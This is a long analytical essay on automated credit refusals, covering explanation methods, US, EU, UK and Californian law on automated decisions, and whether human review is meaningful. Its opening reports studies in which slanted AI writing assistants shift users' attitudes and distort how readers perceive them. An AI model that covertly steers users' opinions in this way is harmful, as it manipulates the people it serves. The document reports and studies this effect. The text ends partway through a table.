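Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-written arguments did. If people had only learned something new from the assistant, reading the same arguments already written should have worked about as well. The researchers think people are persuaded by having written the view themselves. Jakesch and colleagues had found a hint of this, since the posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, before a series of arguments could have won anyone over.

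### From the writer to the reader

All of these results concern the writer. Jakesch and colleagues' diagram of the process also includes the writer's readers, but their experiment did not test the effect on them. The judges who read the posts only labelled the opinion in each sentence, and nobody asked whether the posts had changed the judges' minds.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied readers, but used AI assistants that had not been set to favour an opinion. In the main study, 1,501 people in Britain each wrote paragraphs on three political questions. An AI model then produced another version of each paragraph from either the writer's text, a few bullet points or just a rating of how far the writer agreed. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their view, but they changed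 it in only 23 percent of cases, usually very little. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases.

About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. With AI, writers seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale) and more confident (by 7.8). They also seemed better educated and richer.

Readers' behavior also differed along with these impressions. In one follow-up, 802 readers each decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that sum and could return some of it. Readers gave authors about 1.6 pence more when their paragraphs were AI-assisted. In another, nearly 8,000 readers rated their agreement with a political proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted these ratings 1.4 points more than human-written ones did,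 on a 100-point scale.

Both differences were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across. Where it had changed little, the AI-assisted paragraphs were no more persuasive. Röttger and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted writing gets its effect from this distortion. However, AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the comparisons were partly between competent and poor prose, and a good human editor might have had much the same effect.

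A slanted assistant changes what people write, and AI-assisted writing persuades readers somewhat better than unaided writing. The slant therefore probably reaches readers, but these studies don't measure how much. To find out, researchers would have to show new readers posts written with a slanted assistant, vary who the readers think the writer is, and see whose opinions change. The readers in Röttger and colleagues' study knew nothing about the writers, but a customer may trust a letter more when it comes from her own adviser, as the savings-bank experiment suggests.

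Warning the writers doesn't seem to help. Digital Watch reports that Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried warnings before and after the writing task, and that neither prevented the shift in attitudes. Röttger and colleagues showed some writers a notice saying, among other things, that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme. The notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it.

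Changing the software worked better. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position made no significant difference, but when the researchers had it produce several versions and automatically chose the one likely to distort the writer's position least, the exaggeration fell by more than half. Writers also preferred the AI's version less often, in 49 percent of cases instead of 59, partly because the chosen paragraphs made them seem less confident and less clear. If a bank added such a filter to its advisers' writing assistant, the advisers might like its drafts less.

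## What the applicant is told, and why the employee cannot explain it

An adviser who writes to a customer about a refused loan has to give a reason, whether or not an AI assistant helps her phrase it. Often she has none to give, and any of four obstacles may be the cause.

The model may be hard to interpret, as when it combines hundreds of decision trees. The vendor may keep the calculation secret, as when a credit agency sells the bank a score without revealing the formula. The bank may have the reasons but leave them off the adviser's screen. Or the adviser may see the reasons but be unable to explain them, because nobody has trained her to interpret an entry like "recent credit enquiries" or because the bank forbids her to discuss it. A bank could reasonably impose such a ban, since an adviser who guesses at a reason may contradict the official one.

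A better explanation method makes the model easier to interpret, but someone still has to put the resulting list of factors on the screen and teach the adviser to use it. Some methods can also get around secrecy, because they only need to run many altered applications through the model and record how the score changes. The vendor has to allow this, though, and an agency that sells one score per customer has little reason to.

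Managers at the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied said the systems applied fixed rules. If so, anyone with access to the rules could have traced a red light back to its cause, and interpretation may not have been the problem. A different screen and some training would probably have helped employees more than any advance in explaining complex models.

### How a lender picks its reasons

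A lender makes reason codes from a scorecard by comparing the points an applicant earned on each factor with a reference value, such as the average among other applicants. It then reports the largest shortfalls as standard phrases.

Suppose the woman on parental leave falls 30 points short on income, 12 on recent credit enquiries (she had asked several lenders for quotes) and 5 on time at her address. The bank's letter would list three reasons, with "insufficient income" first. It wouldn't mention factors where she did better than the reference group, such as her record of paying on time.

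"Insufficient income" is accurate, because her income lost her more points than any other factor, but it is likely to mislead her into thinking that the bank considers her salary too low. In fact, the form had no field for her usual salary or her return to work. A reason code can only name a factor that is on the scorecard, so a missing field never appears among the reasons, however carefully the lender calculates them. The adviser sees the same phrase on her screen and has no reason to suspect that information is missing either.

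The size of a shortfall also doesn't show what would have changed the outcome. The woman scored 572 and needed 580 for a yellow light. With the reference number of points for enquiries, she would have had 584, and her application would have gone to an analyst. Five more points for her address would have left her at 577, still a red light. All three reasons are true, but only income or enquiries could have changed the light on its own.

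### Shapley values

In a model built from many decision trees, a low income might lower an applicant's score more if they have also approached several lenders recently, and then it isn't obvious how much of the reduction to attribute to each factor.

Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with such a model, and the model gives these scores to applicants who differ only in income and enquiries:

| Income | Recent enquiries | Score |
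|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 614 |
| Hers | Typical | 594 |
| Typical | Hers | 608 |
| Hers | Hers | 572 |

Together, her income and her enquiries lower her score by 42 points. If we start with the typical applicant and change the income first, income accounts for 20 of those points (614 − 594), but if we change the enquiries first, it accounts for 36 (608 − 572). Neither order is more correct than the other.

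In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem for dividing a group's gains among its members. His method averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Income gets (20 + 36)/2, or 28 points, and enquiries get (6 + 22)/2, or 14, which add up to the full difference of 42. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the method to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP, and it has become a common way to explain individual predictions.

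For a model with n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B + i) − v(B)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the factors. B is the set of factors that come before i in a given order, and v(B) is the model's score for an applicant who has the woman's data for the factors in B and the reference data for all the others. With 20 factors there are more than a million such combinations, so software usually works with a sample or uses the structure of decision trees. On an ordinary scorecard every order gives the same difference, so the Shapley value is the shortfall in points on factor i.

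Some of those mixtures describe people who hardly exist, such as someone with the woman's small allowance and another applicant's large monthly mortgage payment. The model was trained on few cases like that, so its scores for them may mean little, but those scores still enter the average. Shapley values also describe only how the model used the data it received, so, like a reason code, they would report her low income but not the employer's letter.

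### Compared with whom?

Both methods compare the applicant with a reference, and the choice of reference changes the reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) commentary on American rules about refused credit, lets a lender compare the applicant either with people whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for passing, or with all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either.

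With invented averages for the two groups, the woman's results on the scorecard could look like this:

| Factor | Compared with applicants just above the cut-off | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −30 | −33 |
| Recent enquiries | −12 | −36 |
| Time at address | −5 | −10 |
| All other factors together | +37 | +21 |
| Difference in total score | −10 | −58 |

In this example, applicants who only just pass have often made several enquiries themselves, so the woman's enquiries don't stand out and her biggest shortfall is income. When she is compared with all applicants, her enquiries become the biggest shortfall instead. If the bank prints only the main reason, she will worry about her income under the first comparison and about having compared offers under the second, although her application and her score are the same. Both reasons are accurate, and American rules would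 allow either.

The comparison with people just above the cut-off is probably more useful to an applicant who wants to know why she missed out. Comparing this applicant with her own record before the leave would be even more useful, because the only difference would be the 30 points for income. Neither of the averages the CFPB describes would show that.

### What American lenders have to tell people they refuse

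The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the CFPB's Regulation B sets the rules for compliance. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender may not simply refer to its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. An adviser's remark that a customer's "creditworthiness isn't sufficient" would probably not count as a statement of reasons either.

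Beyond this, the rules require fairly little. According to the CFPB, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An American lender could therefore send the woman on parental leave the list "income, credit enquiries, length of residence", and she couldn't even tell from it that her income was too low. An application is complete once the lender has all the information it normally considers, so if it never considers employers' letters, the letter from her employer wouldn't affect its duties.

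When staff take part in the decision, the source of the reasons given to the applicant depends on where the application failed. If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the application passed the score but an employee turned it down, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score fell between approval and refusal, as with a yellow light, and an analyst refused the application, they must come from both.

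An employee's reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that the employee actually reviewed. The bank whose representative said it refused loans on a bad gut feeling would have trouble meeting this requirement, since a gut feeling isn't in the record. An analyst there might search the file afterwards for an acceptable reason, and the applicant couldn't tell that it wasn't the real one. With a scorecard, a regulator can at least recalculate the shortfalls.

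A refused applicant may receive another list. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of enquiries. The CFPB points out that these factors don't replace the lender's own reasons for refusing. The two lists can differ without either being wrong, and an adviser who doesn't know this will find it hard to explain why a customer received both.

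### Whether the guidance on algorithms still stands

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars on what these duties mean for lenders that use complex algorithms. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reports that under Circular 2022-03, a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, later printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), the bureau told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons on its sample forms when those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused someone.

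The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. NCLC (2025), a legal centre for consumers, counts 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still draw on them in court.

Regulation B still requires specific reasons after the withdrawal, and the commentary still requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or scored, with no exception for complicated models. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, which concern unintentional discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, but not the notices. A lender whose model can't yield accurate reasons is therefore still in breach, although the bureau no longer says so explicitly.

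The withdrawal of the 2023 circular may matter more in practice. Under an appendix to the regulation, the CFPB treats "proper use" of its sample forms as satisfying the duty to state reasons. The forms list stock reasons such as insufficient income and length of employment. If a model rejects someone because of an unusual pattern of card spending, the form may list no reason that fits, and the lender might tick the nearest one. The circular had made clear that this was not enough. Without it, an applicant's lawyer would have to rely on the commentary's accuracy requirement and on a note in the appendix (reproduced by CustomsMobile) that the forms are illustrative and may not suit every lender.

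One trade column reports that the CFPB has since changed course. In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the bureau issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026, which holds lenders responsible for explaining decisions made with complex algorithms. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to the mortgage industry. His description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so he may have confused the two, and a single column is thin evidence of a reversal.

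### A phone contract for €10 a month

The GDPR gives people in the EU a right to an explanation, and a dispute in Austria has clarified what that right covers. A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how she had been assessed, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information she received even indicated that her credit standing was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

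An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had to explain more, or at least give adequate grounds for not doing so. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had provided nothing new. CK challenged this before another court, which referred the matter to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the first ruling.

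The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from giving one. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and how.

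An expert in Vienna had taken this to mean that CK should receive the data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the bands within which different data earn the same value. She should also get a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. For a scorecard, that would amount to publishing most of the card. The Court of Justice instead found that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand either.

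Instead, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. The bank could tell the woman on parental leave that with her usual salary she would have scored 602 and got a green light. This is much more useful to her than "insufficient income", because she can reply that she will have that salary again in four months. The adviser could also explain this at the counter without knowing any statistics, if the bank puts it on the adviser's screen.

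These explanations also show people how to raise a score without becoming a better risk, which is a drawback for lenders. On Poretschkin's sample card, an honest list of ways to raise a score would include leaving the income field blank. A lender would do better to correct the card than to use this as an argument for secrecy.

The judgment also limits a company's ability to withhold information as a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The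 authority or court may therefore decide that CK can't see the formula.

The right to an explanation doesn't necessarily help an employee. The duty to explain falls on the company that controls the data, which can meet it with a letter from head office weeks after the conversation at the counter. The operator had bought a result from Dun & Bradstreet, and its staff probably knew no more about the calculation than CK did. The right also applies only to decisions that the GDPR counts as automated, so a bank may argue that it doesn't apply where an adviser or analyst took part.

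### Which explanations help people notice a mistake

The Court expects an explanation to help people contest a decision. To contest it, they must notice something wrong with it, and an experiment at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, suggests that more detailed explanations can make problems harder to notice. The FCA has no specific rule on explaining AI, but its Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need to make properly informed decisions, and to test their communications where appropriate.

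Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 adults in the UK. Each saw five invented credit applications, imagined being the applicant, and decided whether to accept or challenge the algorithm's decision. They earned money for correct answers. Two of the decisions were right, an approval and a refusal. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The algorithm had used false data, namely a debt collection account that the applicant never had.
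- It had relied entirely on one factor, debt collection, and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of existing credit.
- It had failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant received one of four explanations at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it hadn't used, with each item's source and average among past applicants. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows the percentage of each group who correctly challenged the wrongful refusals and the percentage who felt confident that they could challenge a wrong decision.

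| Explanation | False data | Reliance on one factor | Relevant facts ignored | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overview of available data | 92 | 77 | 51 | 72 |
| Factors considered | 94 | 71 | 40 | 78 |
| Combination | 95 | 71 | 36 | 76 |
| Combination and decision rule | 93 | 59 | 31 | 76 |

The overview helped people most in noticing faulty logic, although it told them least about how the algorithm worked. It made false data about two percentage points harder to notice than the list of factors or the combination did, but this disadvantage is small next to its advantage of 11 to 20 points when the algorithm ignored relevant facts. The decision rule did the most harm. Participants who saw it were more confident than those who saw the overview, but more than two thirds of them accepted the refusal of someone who earned £280,000.

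Belton and colleagues suspect that people who can see the logic check whether the algorithm followed it, and forget to ask whether it makes sense. False data may have been easier to spot in the other explanations because they contained fewer items. The experiment wasn't designed to test either idea. General suspicion doesn't explain the overview's success, since 94 percent of the people who saw it accepted the justified refusal, about the same as in the other groups.

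The study used only one example of each mistake, and two of the examples involved unusually rich applicants, so the differences may be larger or smaller in ordinary cases. The researchers also used their own simplified model to help decide which refusals were wrong. Every participant got some explanation, so the results don't show whether a poor explanation is better than none.

The overview looks promising for the woman on parental leave. If it listed her allowance as "monthly income" and gave the application form as the source, she might notice that nothing on the list reflects her return to work. But the experiment didn't include a case like hers, in which the algorithm never received the decisive fact; the participants who missed the £280,000 income had been shown that figure.

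The experiment tested consumers, and advisers may react differently. In the field experiment by Wang and colleagues, loan evaluators who saw an algorithm's rationale became better at overriding it, whereas the British participants got worse at challenging mistakes when they learned more about the logic. Evaluators may know from their work what a sensible rationale looks like, while a layperson has little to compare it with. The two experiments also used different kinds of explanation, so experience may not fully explain the difference. A bank that shows customers and advisers the same explanation would need to test it on both.

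## When a decision passed through staff still counts as automated

CK won a right to an explanation that applies only to automated decisions, and the GDPR attaches other rights to such decisions. A company can therefore owe an applicant less if an employee takes part in refusing her. The law is still partly unsettled on how much the employee has to do before the decision stops being automated.

### Article 22 and the incentive to add a person

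Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it and provides suitable safeguards. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

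If the software refused the woman on parental leave with no employee involved, she could ask for a review by a person, who could read her employer's letter. But if an adviser who has never heard of the letter confirms the refusal first, and this counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies and she loses the right to have someone read the letter. The rest of the GDPR still applies, but its rule that personal data must be accurate wouldn't help her much, because the bank recorded her current income correctly.

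Lawyers have long worried about the word "solely" in Article 22, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. The worry is reasonable, because an employee can confirm a refusal so quickly. At 30 seconds each, 10,000 confirmations take about 83 hours, while 20-minute reviews would take more than 3,300 hours. If both counted as human involvement, a bank that only wanted to escape Article 22 would have no reason to pay for the longer reviews.

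### The regulators' test

In 2017, before the GDPR took effect, the EU's data protection authorities warned companies that they could not avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The warning appears in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, published by the Article 29 Working Party, the authorities' joint body at the time.

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, sets out the guidelines' test in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. When a company assesses the risks of its data processing, it should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

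A risk analyst who spends half a day on a yellow case passes this test easily. The adviser at the counter probably fails it, because she rarely looks beyond the colour and has almost no room to depart from a clear red. She can start a manual process, which is the bank's best argument, but that only lets her send the case to someone else, not change the decision herself. An adviser who doesn't know the manual route exists can't have considered it.

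The guidelines also treat a decision as solely automated when someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. An adviser who only passes on red lights comes close to that description. It is harder to say how much influence is enough. Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) quotes two loan examples from the draft. In one, a person decides on a loan using an automatically produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the applicant receives the result automatically, without meaningful human input. An adviser who usually passes on the result but occasionally starts a manual process falls somewhere between the two. Privacy International, a campaign group, welcomed the warning about fabricated involvement and asked the regulators to strengthen the distinction between the two kinds of decision.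 More than seven years later, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) found that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. According to the judgment, a lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told OQ her score and explained in broad terms how it calculates scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said that it only sent information to its business partners and that they made the decisions about contracts.

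OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. He rejected the complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The Wiesbaden court was concerned that if it could not, OQ might get no explanation of the score. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one, because it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

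Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU found "decision" broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. No one disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had described it as automated in its question.

SCHUFA's defence failed on the remaining issue, the effects on the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU accepted this finding and concluded that the score affects the applicant significantly, even though the bank, not SCHUFA, refuses the loan. It held that an agency's automated scoring is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

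The CJEU also relied on the Wiesbaden court's concern that, if scoring counted only as preparation, companies could get around Article 22 by dividing a decision between an agency and a lender. It added that Article 22 is a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so companies have to obey it even if nobody complains.

The judges looked for human involvement in SCHUFA's calculation of the score and found none, so a bank adviser who signs the refusal doesn't make the score any less automated. The adviser's work, or an analyst's, matters only if it means that the bank no longer draws strongly on the score.

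### What the judgment left open

The judges did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The phrase "in almost all cases" only describes the facts they were given. It's also unclear how to measure reliance. Suppose 1,000 people with low SCHUFA scores apply to a bank, and it refuses 970 of them. That number suggests strong reliance, but if the bank would have refused 900 of them anyway because of missed payments in its own records, the score changed the outcome for only 70. The finding from Wiesbaden resembles the first count, which is easier to make because the second requires working out what the bank would have done without the score.

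Staff may also rely on a score more for one outcome than for another. A bank could refuse nearly everyone with a low score but carefully examine people with high scores, so that the score determines most refusals and few approvals.

The same score could count as an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank, but only as information when it goes to another bank whose analysts often disregard it. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use its scores, which it may not be able to see. Banks have some reason to tell SCHUFA that their staff weigh each case independently, whether or not they do.

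The CJEU did not decide whether OQ's lender had itself made an automated decision. It mentioned the possibility only as an assumption, and the judgment does not describe what the lender's staff did. So the regulators' test is still the main guide to whether a bank's own refusal counts as automated.

Some commentators read the ruling broadly. Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* presents it as a ruling about preparatory acts and stresses that the duties fall on the agency, not just the lender. A commentary in the National Law Review says it is enough that the score in fact rules the person out and the company relying on it then refuses her. Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a wider conclusion on the day of the judgment, comparing credit agencies with AI systems, which are also often used to prepare decisions, as DataGuidance's *Hamburg*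 reports.

On the broadest reading of the judgment, a bank's own rating software makes an automated decision whenever the bank draws strongly on it, whatever the adviser does afterwards. The CJEU's broad notion of a decision supports this reading. So does its concern about circumvention, because a bank can split a decision between its software and its staff as easily as between an agency and itself. But the case involved three parties, and part of the court's reasoning was that the lender lacked the information the applicant needed. A bank that runs its own rating has that information, or could get it, and the applicant knows whom to ask. I expect courts to extend the ruling to some software used within a single company, but the judgment doesn't require it.

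Even the broad reading of the SCHUFA judgment wouldn't give the woman on parental leave a strong claim against SCHUFA. With her usual salary, she would have had a green light and the same SCHUFA score, so the income field on the bank's own form settled her case rather than the score. She would have to show that the bank's refusal was automated, either because the adviser's part was token or because the bank's rating was itself the decision.

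### Germany after the judgment

Whether SCHUFA may continue scoring in this way depends partly on German law, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises. The only such law the Wiesbaden court could find was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, and the court had serious doubts about that section. Section 31 regulates the use of scores, while SCHUFA creates them. The CJEU left the question to the Wiesbaden court, but warned that if section 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would be breaching Article 22's prohibition.

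The German government first proposed a replacement in a February 2024 bill that covered the creation of scores as well as their use. The bill lapsed with the early election a year later. SCHUFA announced a simpler score, based on twelve criteria, that people can work out for themselves. This would help applicants notice mistakes and advisers explain low scores. It doesn't settle the legal problem, since a bank can draw just as strongly on a score that is easy to understand.

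### The EU's AI Act

A company still has duties under the AI Act when a person takes part in a decision. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Three of its articles concern the employee or the applicant.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also tell applicants that it uses such a system. If a decision seriously affects a person, Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

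These duties fall on companies, and the bank can choose which employees oversee the system. It might train its risk analysts to do this and show the advisers only a coloured light. The analysts would then have formal authority to override a red light, but they couldn't use that authority if they never received the red cases. A regulator would have to decide whether this is effective oversight.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed much of this, and Articles 14 and 26 will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. It also weakened a duty that covered ordinary staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who use AI systems understand them sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning. The old wording would have been more useful to an adviser who isn't sure whether her bank's system is an AI.

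The start date for Article 86 is harder to determine. The article is in a different chapter of the Act, and the amended timetable doesn't mention it, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

Another provision makes this dispute less important for lenders. If a system entered service before the new date, the Act's rules on high-risk systems will bind its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A bank could therefore keep using an old scoring system without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86, as long as it made no significant changes to the design. This gives the bank a reason to put off improvements, including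 a new screen for advisers if a regulator would consider that a significant change.

It is doubtful that the Act covers the bank's software if it is a scorecard, and more doubtful if it applies fixed rules. If the Act did cover it, the woman on parental leave would get an explanation of the decision but not a review of it. Unlike the protection in Article 22, she wouldn't lose the explanation because the adviser signed the decision, since Article 86 covers decisions that a company bases on a system's output, including those that a person makes.

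### The United Kingdom

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and the new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who assesses this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which includes credit scoring. That brings reliance on the score into the test for the lender's own decision, whereas the CJEU considered it only in judging the agency. (The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind British courts.)

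The larger change is that lenders no longer need one of the three exceptions to make an ordinary automated decision. Erskine-Fox describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, are still restricted. In other cases, a lender may automate the decision if it informs the applicant and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

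A British lender therefore gains less than a German one from adding a token employee. The employee could still spare it from having to provide safeguards, but it no longer needs her to escape a ban. As a result, more refusals may be openly automated, with a person available afterwards to applicants who ask. An applicant with a letter from her employer might do better this way than with an adviser who confirms the refusal before she can mention the letter. But she has to know that she can ask, so the safeguards depend heavily on the notice she receives.

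The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the responsible minister can specify, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of involvement do or don't count. A minister could therefore decide that an adviser's confirmation is enough. The law firm Stevens & Bolton reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published draft guidance on 31 March 2026. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office, LOTI, and the law firm Shoosmiths, says that public bodies will often have to provide human review and transparency even for decisions that aren't solely automated.

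For the intelligence services, the same Act uses a much weaker test of human involvement. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no one "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official could have objected but never looked at it. If this test applied to banks, the presence of almost any adviser would take a refusal outside the rules.

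### California

California's rules are the most explicit about the employee. The CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), issued by the state's privacy agency, cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business substantially replaces it when it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement, and involvement counts only if the reviewer

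- knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Under the first requirement, a decision by an adviser who doesn't know what a red light means, or how to use it to reach a decision, doesn't count as having human involvement, however much authority she has. The European guidelines also require competence, but California's rules specify what the reviewer has to understand.

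It's less clear what "any other relevant information" includes. The employer's letter is relevant, but the adviser can't analyse a document she has never seen. A bank could say that the adviser reviewed everything in the file, and the woman could reply that nobody asked her for more. The regulations don't specify whether a reviewer has to look for information beyond the file.

Businesses that already use such technology for decisions about loans, housing, education, employment or healthcare must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand and explain on request how the system reached its output. They must also let people opt out, except in some education and employment decisions or where the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer. That reviewer must meet much the same three requirements and consider whatever the person submits. The appeal would be valuable to the woman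 on parental leave, because someone who could change the result would have to consider her letter.

The regulations also list, among the details a business might give in its notice and its later explanation, the role of an employee who is involved without meeting the standard. A bank could write, for instance, that an adviser communicates the result but cannot change it, so that an applicant knows arguing with the adviser won't help. However, the regulations give this only as an example of what an explanation "may include", so a business might be able to leave it out if it adequately describes the use of the output in some other way.

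The Californian rules are likely to benefit few bank customers. Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision Making Technology Regulations*, a law firm's analysis, notes that the underlying statute exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal law on financial privacy. The exemption would cover most of what someone tells a bank when applying for a consumer loan. Although the regulations cover lending decisions, the woman on parental leave would probably have to rely on the federal rules about refusal notices. A sole trader applying for a business loan might have a better chance under the Californian rules, because the federal act concerns financial products for personal or household use.

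### The same refusal under each rule

The table applies each rule to two versions of her refusal. In one, the adviser reports the red light without examining the case. In the other, an analyst who can overrule the software studies the rating and the employer's letter and still refuses. We assume that the rules are in force and cover the bank's software and her data, which is doubtful for the AI Act and unlikely in California.

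| Rule | Adviser reads out the red light | Analyst studies the letter and refuses |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably automated. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, she can have a person review the refusal | Not solely automated, so no right to a further review under Article 22 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the system's role, but no review | The same explanation, if the analyst based the refusal on the rating |
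| UK Act | Probably automated. She can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the refusal | Meaningful involvement, so these safeguards don't apply |
| California | Automated. She can opt out, or appeal if the bank offers that instead | Human involvement, so the rules on automated decisions don't apply |

She loses little in the analyst's version, because someone has already read the letter. A harder case falls between the two: an adviser opens the file, looks at the score for a minute and agrees with it. The woman can't tell from the conversation whether this was a real review. The GDPR requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, as the CJEU noted in the SCHUFA judgment, so she shouldn't have to prove what the adviser did. The bank would need records of what its staff examined and what they could have changed. A confirmation logged 30 seconds after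 the adviser opened the file would be poor evidence of a review.

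## Who is held responsible when the employee could not have known

A bank's records may show that an adviser confirmed a refusal in 30 seconds, but not who should be held responsible for it. If an outside firm built the invented bank's scorecard, and the woman on parental leave complains that the refusal was a mistake, everyone she could complain about has a defence.

| Person | Knew | Didn't know | Defence |
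|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at the outside firm | The card counts only current income | Where the bank would set the cut-off, or who would apply | "We only supplied a score" |
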